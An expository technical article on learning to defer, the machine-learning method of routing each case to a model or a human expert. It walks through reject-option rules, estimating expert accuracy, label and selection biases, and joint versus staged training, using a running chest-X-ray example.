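# Learning to defer: predicting model and human expert errors to decide who handles each case

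## The decision to defer and the two errors it compares

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for dividing decisions between a trained model and a human expert. For each case, a deferral system either answers or passes the case to the expert, whose answer is final. Developers train the system on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and the expert's answer, to predict whether the model or the expert is less likely to be wrong on a new case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, name two uses. In content moderation, an algorithm filters out the easy cases and human moderators screen the rest. With chest X-rays, a model could sort the scans and leave some to radiologists.

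In medical imaging, for example, the input x is the scan and anything else the software receives, and the true label y is "disease" or "no disease" (in general, one of K classes). The classifier h produces a label h(x). The expert, a radiologist, gives an answer m, which can differ from y. The deferral rule r, which many papers call the rejector or the router, selects the classifier's answer when r(x) = 0 and the radiologist's when r(x) = 1. Two probabilities matter for each scan: the classifier accuracy c(x), which is the chance that h(x) is correct, and the expert accuracy α(x), which is the chance that m is correct.

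Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 700 of them clear and 300 unclear, with these accuracies, invented for illustration:

| Scans | Number | Classifier right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 679 (97%) | 651 (93%) |
| Unclear | 300 | 210 (70%) | 270 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 889 | 921 |

If the hospital had to use one reader for every scan, it would choose the radiologist and accept 79 errors. If the classifier keeps the clear scans and the radiologist takes the unclear ones, the team gets 679 + 270 = 949 right and makes 51 errors. The improvement comes entirely from how the scans are assigned. If the assignment is reversed, the same two readers get only 861 right, fewer than either would alone.

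### The reject option

The idea of a classifier that sometimes declines to answer is much older than learning to defer. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to find the machine with the lowest overall risk. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between how often such a system errs and how often it rejects. This approach is called the reject option. The system may abstain, with a fixed penalty for each abstention.

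Call that amount λ, and let an error cost 1 and a correct answer 0. Write η_k(x) for the probability that the true label is k given the input x. The best available answer is the most probable class, and it is wrong with probability 1 − max_k η_k(x). Abstaining costs λ. The cheaper course is therefore to abstain whenever

$$\max_k \eta_k(x) \le 1-\lambda ,$$

which is the form that *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives for Chow's rule with any number of classes. With two classes λ has to lie below one half, since a coin toss already costs that much. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through λ = 0.2: the classifier answers only when one class has a probability above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Applied to the 1,000 scans, this threshold rejects the unclear ones and keeps the clear ones, which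 happens to be the best split.

It is hard to say what λ stands for. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri suggest in *Learning with Rejection* (2016) that it could be the cost of additional medical tests, or of routing a caller to a customer representative. Franc, Prusa and Voracek point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that such a cost is hard to state when errors and rejections are measured in different units. One can avoid stating a cost by capping the error rate on the cases the classifier answers, or by fixing the share of cases it must answer. Franc et al. proved that all these formulations lead to the same strategy, which is to predict the most probable class and reject the inputs on which that prediction is most likely to be wrong. None of the formulations includes information about the person who receives the rejected cases.

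### Charging the expert's own error

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer to correct this omission. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but performs badly on non-pigmented melanoma. A reject option would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. If there are other illnesses the doctor knows well, those cases are worth handing over even when the model is fairly confident.

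If the radiologist in the running example were right on only 60% of the unclear scans, Chow's rule with λ = 0.2 would still hand them over, because nothing about the classifier has changed. The team would then get 679 + 180 = 859 scans right, 30 fewer than the classifier alone. Knowing the radiologist's average accuracy would not prevent this mistake, because that average would now be 83.1%, still higher than the classifier's 70% on unclear scans. Detecting the mistake requires knowing the radiologist's accuracy on the unclear scans themselves.

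Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the constant cost with the loss that the expert actually incurs on each case. They worked with logarithmic losses and two classes. Mozannar and Sontag extended the formulation to many classes and wrote it as a plain error rate, the system loss:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x)\,\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\;+\;\big(1-r(x)\big)\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y]\,\Big]$$

𝕀[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the expectation is taken over inputs, labels and expert answers. The loss counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it defers. For the team above, the system loss is 51 errors in 1,000 cases, or 5.1%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) still starts from the same formula.

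The best policy follows from looking at one input at a time. Fix x. If the system keeps the case and answers k, it errs with probability 1 − η_k(x), so the best it can do by answering is 1 − max_k η_k(x). If it defers, it errs with probability 1 − α(x). It should take the smaller of the two, which gives the Bayes rule for deferral:

$$r^*(x)=1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \alpha(x)\ \ge\ \max_k \eta_k(x)$$

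Since h and r may be any functions, the choice at one x does not restrict the choice at another, so a policy can minimise the error at every x, which also minimises the average error. When the classifier and the expert have equal error at x, either choice is optimal. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves the same result for several experts by comparing the classifier with the best expert, and assigns ties to the classifier.

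The rule assumes that η and α are known and that the classifier is the best possible one. For an actual classifier with accuracy c(x), the comparison is between α(x) and c(x), as in the table. Developers can't minimise the system loss directly by gradient methods, so they train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

Under the Bayes rule, using a fixed cost of abstaining is equivalent to assuming that the expert is equally likely to be right on every input. If α(x) has the same value α for every input, the rule becomes Chow's, with λ = 1 − α. Madras and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their training objective, showing that learning to defer and learning to reject are the same when the expert's loss is constant.

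Consulting the expert may also take time or money. Mozannar and Sontag account for this by adding a penalty λ to the expert's error for each deferred case, so the system defers only when α(x) − λ is at least max_k η_k(x). *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives a similar rule for a classifier that is already trained and fixed. Under that rule, the system defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set threshold. In the running example, the radiologist's advantage on unclear scans is 20 percentage points, so a penalty of λ = 0.25 would leave every scan with the classifier.

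### Why an expert can beat the best classifier

No classifier that uses only x can be right more often than max_k η_k(x), however much data it is trained on. Suppose the software can't distinguish between the 300 unclear scans, which come from 210 healthy patients and 90 ill ones. The most accurate option is to answer "no disease" every time, which is wrong for the 90 ill patients. A radiologist who has also read the patients' histories or seen last year's scans may tell many of the ill patients from the healthy ones and get 270 right.

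The expert's accuracy α(x) can exceed the largest class probability, max_k η_k(x), only if the expert responds to something related to y that x leaves out. The expert is correct when m = y, so α(x) is the sum over k of P(m = k, y = k | x). If m and y are independent given x, each term factors into P(m = k | x) · η_k(x). Then α(x) is a weighted average of the class probabilities, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

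*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, treats the human as a function of two inputs, the features x that the model also receives and additional expertise z. The deferral rule has no access to z, so it has to estimate from x alone whether z is likely to help. It can learn that radiologists do well on a certain kind of unclear scan, but not which 30 of 300 such scans a particular radiologist will misread.

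Real classifiers also fall short of the best accuracy their inputs allow, because data and model capacity are limited, and an expert may beat them for that reason alone. More training data can close that gap, but it can't make up for information the classifier never receives.

Madras and colleagues tested deferral with simulated experts, neural networks that received one piece of information the main model lacked. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, the extra information was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, and the expert erred on 24% of cases against the model's 29%. On a set of health insurance records, it was the patient's main condition, and the expert erred on 16% of cases against the model's 21%. In a further test, they flipped 30% of the expert's answers for one subgroup, younger defendants in COMPAS and men in the health records,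 which made the expert less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still beat both the model and the expert, and they sent the expert more cases from the subgroup where it was reliable and fewer from the other. These results are convincing evidence that the mechanism works, but they are a poor guide to the size of the gain with real people, particularly on COMPAS, where the extra information revealed the outcome for some defendants.

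Tests against real readings are recent, and their results are weaker. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays annotated by radiologists, whom it pooled into a single expert. The AI model was right on 92.0% of the labels and the pooled radiologists on 91.9%. Ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0%, no better than the model alone. On two larger datasets with simulated AI errors, it was more accurate than either the model or the expert alone, reaching 95.0% against 91.0% for the better of the two on one dataset and 95.3% against 94.0% on the other.

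Deferral can improve accuracy even when the model and the expert are equally accurate on average. An ideal team's accuracy is the average over inputs of whichever is larger, c(x) or α(x), and this exceeds both individual averages if each party is better than the other on some inputs. To achieve a gain, the rule must be able to identify those inputs. Sun and colleagues suspect that their system overfitted, meaning that it learned chance patterns in a small dataset. The simulation may also have made the task easier, because it generated the model's errors at a rate set for each disease, which is a simple pattern to learn.

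### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier keeps, and the deferral rate is one minus coverage. In the running example they are 70% and 30%. Franc and colleagues pair coverage with the selective risk, the error rate on the kept cases, which here is 21 in 700, or 3%. The system loss also includes the expert's errors on the deferred cases, giving 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.1%. Reporting only coverage and selective risk can hide poor team performance. With the weaker radiologist, who is right on 60% of the unclear scans, both figures stay the same while the system loss rises to 14.1%.

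A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8. Deferral needs calibrated estimates of both the classifier's accuracy and the expert's, because the rule compares them. If the classifier's estimated accuracy is 95% on unclear scans where it is right on 70%, the system will leave them all to the classifier, and the number of correct readings will fall from 949 back to 889.

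Besides being calibrated, the estimates must distinguish the cases where the classifier is stronger from the cases where the expert is. A classifier that reports 88.9% confidence on every scan is perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 scans, and so is an estimate of 92.1% for the radiologist on every scan, but comparing those two numbers sends every scan to the radiologist.

### What can change after training

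The system learns from a sample of triples (x, y, m), and the probability of a triple factors into three parts:

$$P(x,y,m)=P(x)\;P(y\mid x)\;P(m\mid x,y)$$

Distribution shift means that at least one of these parts differs between training and use. A change in P(x) alone is called covariate shift. For example, unclear images may become more common after a hospital buys a portable scanner. A change in P(y | x) alters what a given image implies, as when a new disease leaves the same shadow on the lung as an old one. Punzi and colleagues also list prior shift, a change in how common each label is. If an illness spreads while ill and healthy lungs each look the same as before, both P(x) and P(y | x) change.

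The third part concerns the expert. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Such a drop can happen without any change in the patients. Experts can also improve or adopt new habits. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) listed changing data and changing decision-makers among the problems that learning to defer had not addressed.

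The three parts affect the Bayes rule differently. Expert accuracy, α(x), is the sum over k of η_k(x) · P(m = k | x, y = k), so a change in how likely each label is for a given image can alter both sides of the comparison, while radiologist fatigue changes only α(x). A change in the mix of inputs alone changes neither side, but it may bring in many scans of a kind for which the system's estimates of both were never accurate.

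## Collecting the expert's decisions and modelling expert accuracy

The Bayes rule requires α(x) for every input, which developers have to estimate from past cases. For each case they need the input x, the true label y and the expert's answer m. Mozannar and Sontag assume that the pairs (x, y) are independent draws from the population of cases, and that each m is a draw from the answers this expert would give to a case with that input and label.

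A hospital already has scans in its archive, and the true labels may come from later lab tests or from a vote among several readers. The expert's answers are harder to get because they have to come from the person who will receive the deferred cases. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) say in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that having one expert label a whole dataset is infeasible and perhaps unnecessary. They work with a large set of pairs (x, y) and a much smaller set of triples that add the expert's answer. The classifier can learn from the pairs, but only the triples carry information about the expert. Working conditions also affect how accurate the expert appears. For example, a radiologist may look less accurate when reading archived scans without the patients' histories than on the ward.

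### Fitting α(x)

Give each recorded answer a score s, equal to 1 if m = y and 0 otherwise. Then train a model a(x) to predict s from x, by minimising the log loss over the n triples:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s_i\log a(x_i)+(1-s_i)\log\big(1-a(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

At a single input x, the expected value of this loss is −α(x) log a − (1 − α(x)) log(1 − a). Its derivative with respect to a is zero when a = α(x), so a flexible enough model with enough data recovers the expert's accuracy. Once trained, the model takes only x as input.

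One could instead train a model to predict the expert's answer m. With K classes, there are K − 1 possible wrong answers, and Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* that learning which one an expert will give makes the task needlessly complex unless the expert systematically confuses certain classes. The Bayes rule doesn't use that information.

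### How far 50 answers go

Suppose a radiologist has read 50 unclear scans and got 45 right. The estimate of α for such scans is 90%. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With p̂ = 0.9, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 78.6% to 95.7%. The classifier in the running example is right on 70% of unclear scans, which is well below the interval, so 50 answers are enough to justify deferring. If a better classifier were right on 85% of them, that figure would fall inside the interval, and the radiologist could plausibly be six points worse than the classifier or almost eleven points better. A radiologist whose true accuracy was 80% would still get 45 or more out of 50 right about one time in twenty. If the radiologist continued to get 90%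 right, it would take about 200 answers to raise the lower end of the interval above 85%.

That calculation is for one kind of scan. If the 50 answers cover ten kinds equally, there are five answers for each, and a perfect five out of five gives an interval from 57% to 100%. A fitted model addresses this shortage by using the expert's answers on similar inputs to estimate α(x) at inputs the expert never saw. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the expert's accuracy is similar on similar inputs.

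A good expert makes few errors, so a small sample of their answers may contain none. If a radiologist is right 90% of the time, a sample of 12 answers has a 28% chance of containing no errors, and a model can't learn from such a sample where the radiologist errs.

### When the expert has labelled only a few cases

Hemmer and colleagues use the large set of pairs (x, y) to make up for the shortage of expert answers. They first train a network on all the true labels, so that it turns each image into a short list of numbers on which images of the same class lie close together. They then train a small model on those numbers to predict whether the expert is right. It learns from the few recorded answers and also from the unanswered cases, using its own confident predictions as labels (semi-supervised learning). Finally, they fill in each missing answer with the true label if the model predicts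 that the expert would be right, and with a random wrong class otherwise. Any deferral algorithm can then train on the completed dataset.

Tests of this approach used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs, with simulated experts, and chest X-rays with one radiologist's real readings for airspace opacity. In both tests, teams trained with six expert answers per class reached about 99% of the accuracy that the same algorithms achieved with every answer available, and they beat both the classifier alone and the expert alone. For the X-rays, this meant twelve readings in total.

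Hemmer and colleagues scored the predicted answers with the F0.5-score, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. On the radiologist, one version of their method scored 92.3 with 8 recorded answers and 92.0 with 500. A predictor that marked every answer as correct would score about the same for a radiologist who was right on roughly nine scans in ten. The method may therefore have learned the radiologist's average accuracy and little about where the errors fall. Deferral with a constant α is Chow's rule, which can still make a team perform better than either member by handing over the cases where the classifier is unsure. The evidence is better for the weaker simulated expert, who was right on 60 of the 100 kinds of object. The method scored 84 with 120 of this expert's answers, whereas marking every answer as correct would score about 65 for an expert who is right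 60% of the time.

Made-up answers may also be worse for some patients than for others. Compared with training on the full set of readings, training with made-up answers increased differences in accuracy between age groups for all three deferral algorithms, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on average. It reduced differences between men and women for two of them. Hemmer and colleagues concluded that the made-up answers did not systematically amplify bias, but the age result is worth checking on a larger dataset.

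Later methods need even less data from each expert. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) condenses a few demonstrations into a numerical profile of the expert and uses it to generate the missing training answers. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) needs no expert answers on the training images.

### When answers are missing

When there are several experts, each has usually answered only some of the cases. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* that if the gaps are filled first and the deferral system is trained afterwards, the second stage treats wrong guesses from the first as facts and may amplify them. They instead fit everything together with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current models to compute a probability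 for each possible missing answer and for each possible choice of who should handle the case. The second refits the models of the experts, the classifier and the deferral rule to the data weighted by those probabilities. A guess about a missing answer therefore stays a probability, which later rounds can revise.

Nguyen and colleagues deleted answers at random and averaged the team's accuracy over all levels of coverage. The table gives these averages, in per cent, for one dataset with simulated experts (CIFAR-100) and two with real annotators. "Filled in first" is a variant of Hemmer and colleagues' approach.

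| Dataset | No answers missing | 70% missing, gaps left empty | 70% missing, filled in first | 70% missing, fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 simulated experts | 75.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang, 2 experts | 89.5 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone, 8 experts | 79.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

Joint fitting performs best in every row. On CIFAR-100, filling the gaps first did worse than leaving them empty. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to their simulated experts, whose errors were random flips between classes, so similar images did not get similar answers. Pooling depends on experts answering similarly on similar images. *Semi Supervised Learning to Defer Algorithm for Lung Disease Diagnosis* (2024) builds this assumption into the training loss with a term that favours similar predicted answers for similar scans.

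In the MiceBone row, every method did better with 70% of the experts' answers removed. The experts' accuracy in that dataset differed between the training and test images. With all the answers, the basic system favoured the annotator with the best training record, who did less well on the test images, but with most answers removed it happened to favour someone else. Collecting more of an expert's decisions therefore helps little if the expert's accuracy later changes.

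### When experts also set the true label

A model of α(x) estimates how often the expert agrees with the label y, so errors in y cause errors in the estimate. In the X-ray data that Hemmer and colleagues used, a panel of three radiologists set the label for each image, and the individual readings came from the same three people. Because each radiologist helped set the labels, their agreement with those labels will overstate their accuracy.

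A simple case illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose three readers answer a yes-or-no question independently, each is right with probability p, and the majority sets the label. A reader disagrees with the majority only when both of the others give the opposite answer, which has probability p(1 − p), so the reader's apparent accuracy is 1 − p(1 − p). This exceeds the true accuracy p by (1 − p)², which is one percentage point on easy scans with p = 0.9 and nine points on hard scans with p = 0.7, where the reader appears to be right 79% of the time.

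An equally good radiologist from outside the panel, by contrast, appears less accurate than they are. On the hard scans, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, and the outsider agrees with it on only 61%. Using panel members as the recorded experts makes deferral look more attractive than it is, especially on hard cases, while using outsiders makes it look less attractive. Developers can reduce the first problem by leaving the expert's own vote out of the label, though a panel of three then has no tie-breaker. Using a lab result or the later course of the illness as the label avoids both problems, if either is available.

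Majority voting also leaves some errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid three online workers per image to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Individual answers differed from the official label about 18% of the time, and the majority vote differed on 9% of images. Official labels can also be questionable. In CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues found pictures of a man holding a flatfish that are officially labelled "flatfish". A worker's correct answer of "man" will be counted as an error in a model of α(x).

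### When someone chose which cases the expert saw

Hospital archives seldom contain a radiologist's answers on a random set of scans, because someone chose which scans to send for a reason. The archive therefore gives an estimate of P(m = y | x, t = 1), where t = 1 means the case went to the expert. This equals α(x) only if, among cases with the same x, whether a case was sent is independent of whether the expert would be right.

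The radiologist would read 270 of the 300 unclear scans correctly, an accuracy of 90%. If a technician passes on only the 100 that look most puzzling and the radiologist reads 80 of them correctly, the archive will show an accuracy of 80%, because it omits the other 200 scans, of which the radiologist would have read 190 correctly. Based on the archived figure, a classifier that is right on 85% of unclear scans would keep all 300, and the hospital would get 15 fewer correct readings than if the radiologist had read them all. Collecting more cases selected this way would narrow the interval around 80% but would not correct the estimate.

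If the technician's choice depended only on information in x, the estimate of α(x) would be unbiased wherever there were data, but some kinds of scan might have none. The same is true when an algorithm chooses which cases the expert labels, as Charusaie and colleagues do to save effort. Recording the technician's judgement and adding it to x therefore removes the bias. Sending the expert a random sample of all cases removes it more reliably, but it uses some expert time on scans the classifier could have handled.

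True labels can also be missing selectively, for instance when only patients with suspicious scans have a biopsy. Dervovic and Cashmore warn in *Model Evaluation in the Dark* that dropping unlabelled cases can bias the evaluation of a classifier, especially when the chance of a missing label depends on the label itself. They fill in the missing labels many times and report the spread of the resulting scores. A deferral system in service also produces incomplete data. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the system receives an expert's answer only after paying for it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that receives the true label only for cases it has deferred.

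Neither Hemmer and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested their remedies against this problem. Both picked at random which expert answers to keep, and random gaps don't bias the estimate.

### Simulated experts and CIFAR-10H

Most papers on learning to defer simulate the expert instead of collecting real decisions. Hemmer and colleagues simulated an expert who is always right on 60 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and guesses on the rest, favouring similar objects. Nguyen and colleagues simulated experts who are always right on 10 of 20 broader classes and wrong half the time on the other 10. Simulation gives an answer for every image without asking a person, and the researcher knows the true α(x) and can check the estimate against it.

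On a favoured class, the simulation copies the true label, so such an expert recognises a blurred truck as reliably as a sharp one. People find some images in a class harder than others. Wei and colleagues tested whether workers' errors on CIFAR-10 depend only on the class of the image. They sorted the images of each class into five groups of similar appearance and compared the workers' errors across groups with simulated errors that had the same overall rates for each class. The human and simulated errors differed far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). They also trained an ordinary network on each kind of label, and its test accuracy was 4 to 9 points higher with the simulated errors than with the human ones.

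The omission matters for deferral because classifiers struggle with difficult images too. In an invented example, a classifier is right on 98% of clear images and 58% of ambiguous ones, and one image in five is ambiguous, so it is right on 90% overall. If a person has the same two accuracies, no deferral rule can raise the team above 90%. If the person is replaced with a simulated expert who is also right on 90% overall, but who gets every image right in half the classes and 80% in the other half regardless of difficulty, the best deferral rule raises the team to 97.2%. A gain measured with a simulated expert can therefore come entirely from how the researcher distributed the expert's errors.

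*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of real people's labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Peterson and colleagues asked 2,571 online workers to sort 200 images each, 20 from every class, and showed them an obvious image every 20 trials to check their attention. After removing 14 workers who failed these checks, they had 511,400 labels, about 51 per image. They considered the images' low resolution, 32 by 32 pixels, an advantage because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs.

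With 51 answers to an image, one can estimate directly how often people get it right, and so how difficult it is. But this measures the accuracy of people in general. If one of the 51 answers is drawn at random to play the expert, the expert is in effect a different person each time, which obscures any individual's strengths. Following a single worker means relying on small samples again. For a worker who gets 18 out of 20 right in a class, the interval for accuracy runs from 70% to 97%. A worker's accuracy also isn't constant. Mou and colleagues found nine workers who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy still fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

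Some of the recorded errors are also doubtful. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) shows CIFAR-10 images whose official label contradicts the workers' answers and appears to be wrong.

The workers also saw the same pixels that the classifier receives, so CIFAR-10H does not capture the advantage of an expert who has information missing from x, such as a patient's history.

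## Predicting the two errors separately and comparing them

With a model a(x) of the expert's accuracy in hand, developers need only an estimate of the classifier's accuracy to build the simplest deferral system:

1. Train the classifier h on all the pairs (x, y), as if there were no expert.
2. Estimate its accuracy at each input. This estimate, ĉ(x), can be the highest class probability that h reports, or the output of a second model that predicts whether h is right.
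3. Fit a(x) to the triples (x, y, m).
4. Defer a new case if a(x) ≥ ĉ(x).

If step 2 uses a second model, that model should train on cases that h did not train on. A large network can get almost all of its training cases right, so those cases are little help in predicting where it will err.

Step 4 is the Bayes rule when h outputs the true class probabilities η_k(x) and a(x) equals α(x), because h then predicts the most probable class and ĉ(x) equals max_k η_k(x). For a weaker classifier, perfect estimates of c(x) and α(x) still give the best deferral rule for that classifier. The estimates only have to be in the right order. In the running example, the classifier is right on 70% of unclear scans and the radiologist on 90%, and estimates of 78% and 82% would lead to the same decision as the true accuracies.

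### A test on diabetic eye disease

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to deciding from photographs of the retina whether a patient with diabetes needed to see an eye specialist. They trained one network to grade the photographs and two small ones to predict errors, because deep networks' probabilities are often badly calibrated. They then ranked the photographs by predicted doctor error minus predicted algorithm error, and gave the algorithm those at the top. Judged against a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion, the doctors erred on about 5.5% of photographs and the algorithm on 4%. The best division of the photographs between them reduced the error to about 3.5%.

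Some of that improvement came from extra readings per photograph rather than from sorting the photographs well. Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of doctors' readings fixed, so when the algorithm took half the photographs, each of the others could get two readings instead of one. They also estimated doctor error indirectly, by training a model to predict whether doctors would disagree with one another. A photograph that all the doctors misread in the same way therefore counted as easy.

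Ranking the photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty, with no model of the doctors, also beat both the doctors and the algorithm, but by less. It identified 35% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no errors, and the two error models raised this to 44%. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the photographs by actual errors instead of predicted errors, the doctors and algorithm together did much better. The researchers concluded that better error prediction might be worth more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

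### Why separate training can fail

Mozannar and Sontag point out that this method is consistent, which means that it reaches the lowest possible system loss with unlimited data and no restriction on the functions it can learn. The method can fail in practice because real classifiers come from a limited class of functions, such as linear ones. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. No straight line separates the labels in both groups, so a linear classifier trained to minimise its average error is likely to fit neither. The system would do better if the classifier were fitted to the smaller group and the expert handled the larger one.

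Suppose a hospital has scans of 600 adults and 400 children, and half of each group have a bright spot. The spot indicates disease in children and health in adults. The radiologist reads every adult scan correctly but only 60% of the children's. A linear classifier adds a score for "child" to a score for "spot", so it can't represent a sign whose meaning reverses between groups. It can classify at most three of the four combinations of age group and spot correctly. When trained on all the scans, it misclassifies one of the two smallest combinations, say the 200 children with a spot, and gets the other 800 scans right.

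The best deferral rule for that classifier sends those 200 children to the radiologist, who reads 120 of them correctly, so the team gets 920 right. If the classifier had learned from the children only, it would have read all 400 correctly, and the team would have made no errors with the adults going to the radiologist. The 80 errors come from step 1, which used the classifier's limited capacity on adults it did not need to read. Bad estimates did not cause them, since the deferral rule used the exact accuracies of both the classifier and the radiologist.

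Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 200 randomly generated datasets with two groups, ten input variables and linear models. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). It also matched a benchmark that was given each case's group. However, joint training did better than separate training only when the classifier's part of the training loss excluded cases the expert had got right.

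The difference was smaller with large neural networks. On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, joint training was ahead by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images, it reached 70.1%, against 62.3% for separate training. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this larger gap partly to the separate method having to train two networks. In a test with human labels from CIFAR-10H, joint training reached 96.3%, while separate training reached 95.1%, no better than the 95.2% of the human answers alone.

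Comparing accuracies also does not account for which errors the team makes. In a further test on tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. The difference was 3 points for a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both kinds. When the system assigned each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident, the difference rose to 44.9 points.

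### How much joint training can gain

Charusaie and colleagues put bounds on the loss from training in stages. They measure the complexity of a class of functions by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Write d_h for the VC dimension of the classifiers and d_r for that of the deferral rules. Let Δ be the gap in system loss between staged and joint training, for the least favourable data and expert and the most favourable pair of classes with those dimensions. For two classes of label, they proved that

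$$\frac{1}{d_h+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d_r}{d_h}$$

The lower bound applies to every choice of classes. Linear classifiers with two inputs have a VC dimension of 3, so staged training loses about 25 percentage points for some combination of data and expert. The example of adults and children comes close to this loss if the two groups are almost equal in size and the radiologist misreads every child's scan. The staged classifier then misreads nearly a quarter of all scans, and the radiologist can't correct any of them. Joint training still makes no errors.

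As the classifier becomes more complex, both bounds fall. A classifier that could combine "child" and "spot" would read all 1,000 scans correctly, so training it with the radiologist in mind would gain nothing. The upper bound is informative only when the classifier is much more complex than the deferral rule, since a gap can never exceed 1. Even then, it describes the best-chosen pair of classes, so a particular pair may do worse. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, Charusaie and colleagues also found that the advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier.

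These bounds assume unlimited data. In practice triples are scarce, and joint training can use only triples, while a staged classifier can also learn from the pairs. Charusaie and colleagues proved that if the class of classifiers contains the best possible one, the part of the error bound that comes from learning the classifier depends on the number of pairs under staged training and on the number of triples under joint training. In their CIFAR-10 tests, staged training did better when the expert had labelled only a small part of the data. Training the joint system on the pairs first and then on the triples reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

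This seems to contradict the eight-point advantage that Mozannar and Sontag found for joint training with 2,000 images. But every image in that test had an expert answer, so the staged method had no extra data to use.

### Choosing which cases the expert labels

If the expert can answer on request, developers can choose the most informative cases to ask about. Charusaie and colleagues' algorithm, called Disagreement on Disagreements, starts with a set of candidate models that predict where the expert errs. It finds inputs on which at least two candidates disagree, asks the expert about some of them, and discards every candidate that an answer contradicts. After several rounds, it uses a surviving candidate to fill in the expert's errors on the pairs, then trains the classifier and the deferral rule together on the completed data.

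Suppose an expert is always right below some value of x and always wrong above it, and there are 100 candidates for that value. A question near the middle of the range that is still uncertain rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so seven well-placed questions are enough. Questions placed at random would mostly land where all the remaining candidates give the same prediction. In general, halving the error takes about four times as many expert answers with randomly chosen cases, but only a roughly constant number of extra answers with the algorithm.

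The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. Some classifier and deferral rule in the chosen classes must make no errors together, and the expert's errors must be perfectly predictable from x. The radiologist in the running example violates the second assumption, because their errors on unclear scans can't be predicted from the image. A single unpredictable error would make the algorithm discard the otherwise correct candidate. Charusaie and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data that met this assumption, with one input variable and an expert who was wrong exactly when x exceeded 0.3. It needed fewer expert answers than staged or joint training to reach a similar error. Real experts would require a version that tolerates some contradictions, which Charusaie and colleagues leave to future work. When there are several experts, asking only some of them about each example also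 reduces labelling, an approach that *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) credits to DeSalvo and colleagues (2025).

### Alternating between the classifier and the deferral rule

Developers can also keep the two parts separate but train each in turn. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) start from a fixed classifier and a cap on the share of cases the expert can take. They prove that the best rule still compares the two expected losses, and that the cap only determines how large the expert's advantage must be for a case to be deferred. Any advantage is enough if the cap leaves room for every case the expert would handle better.

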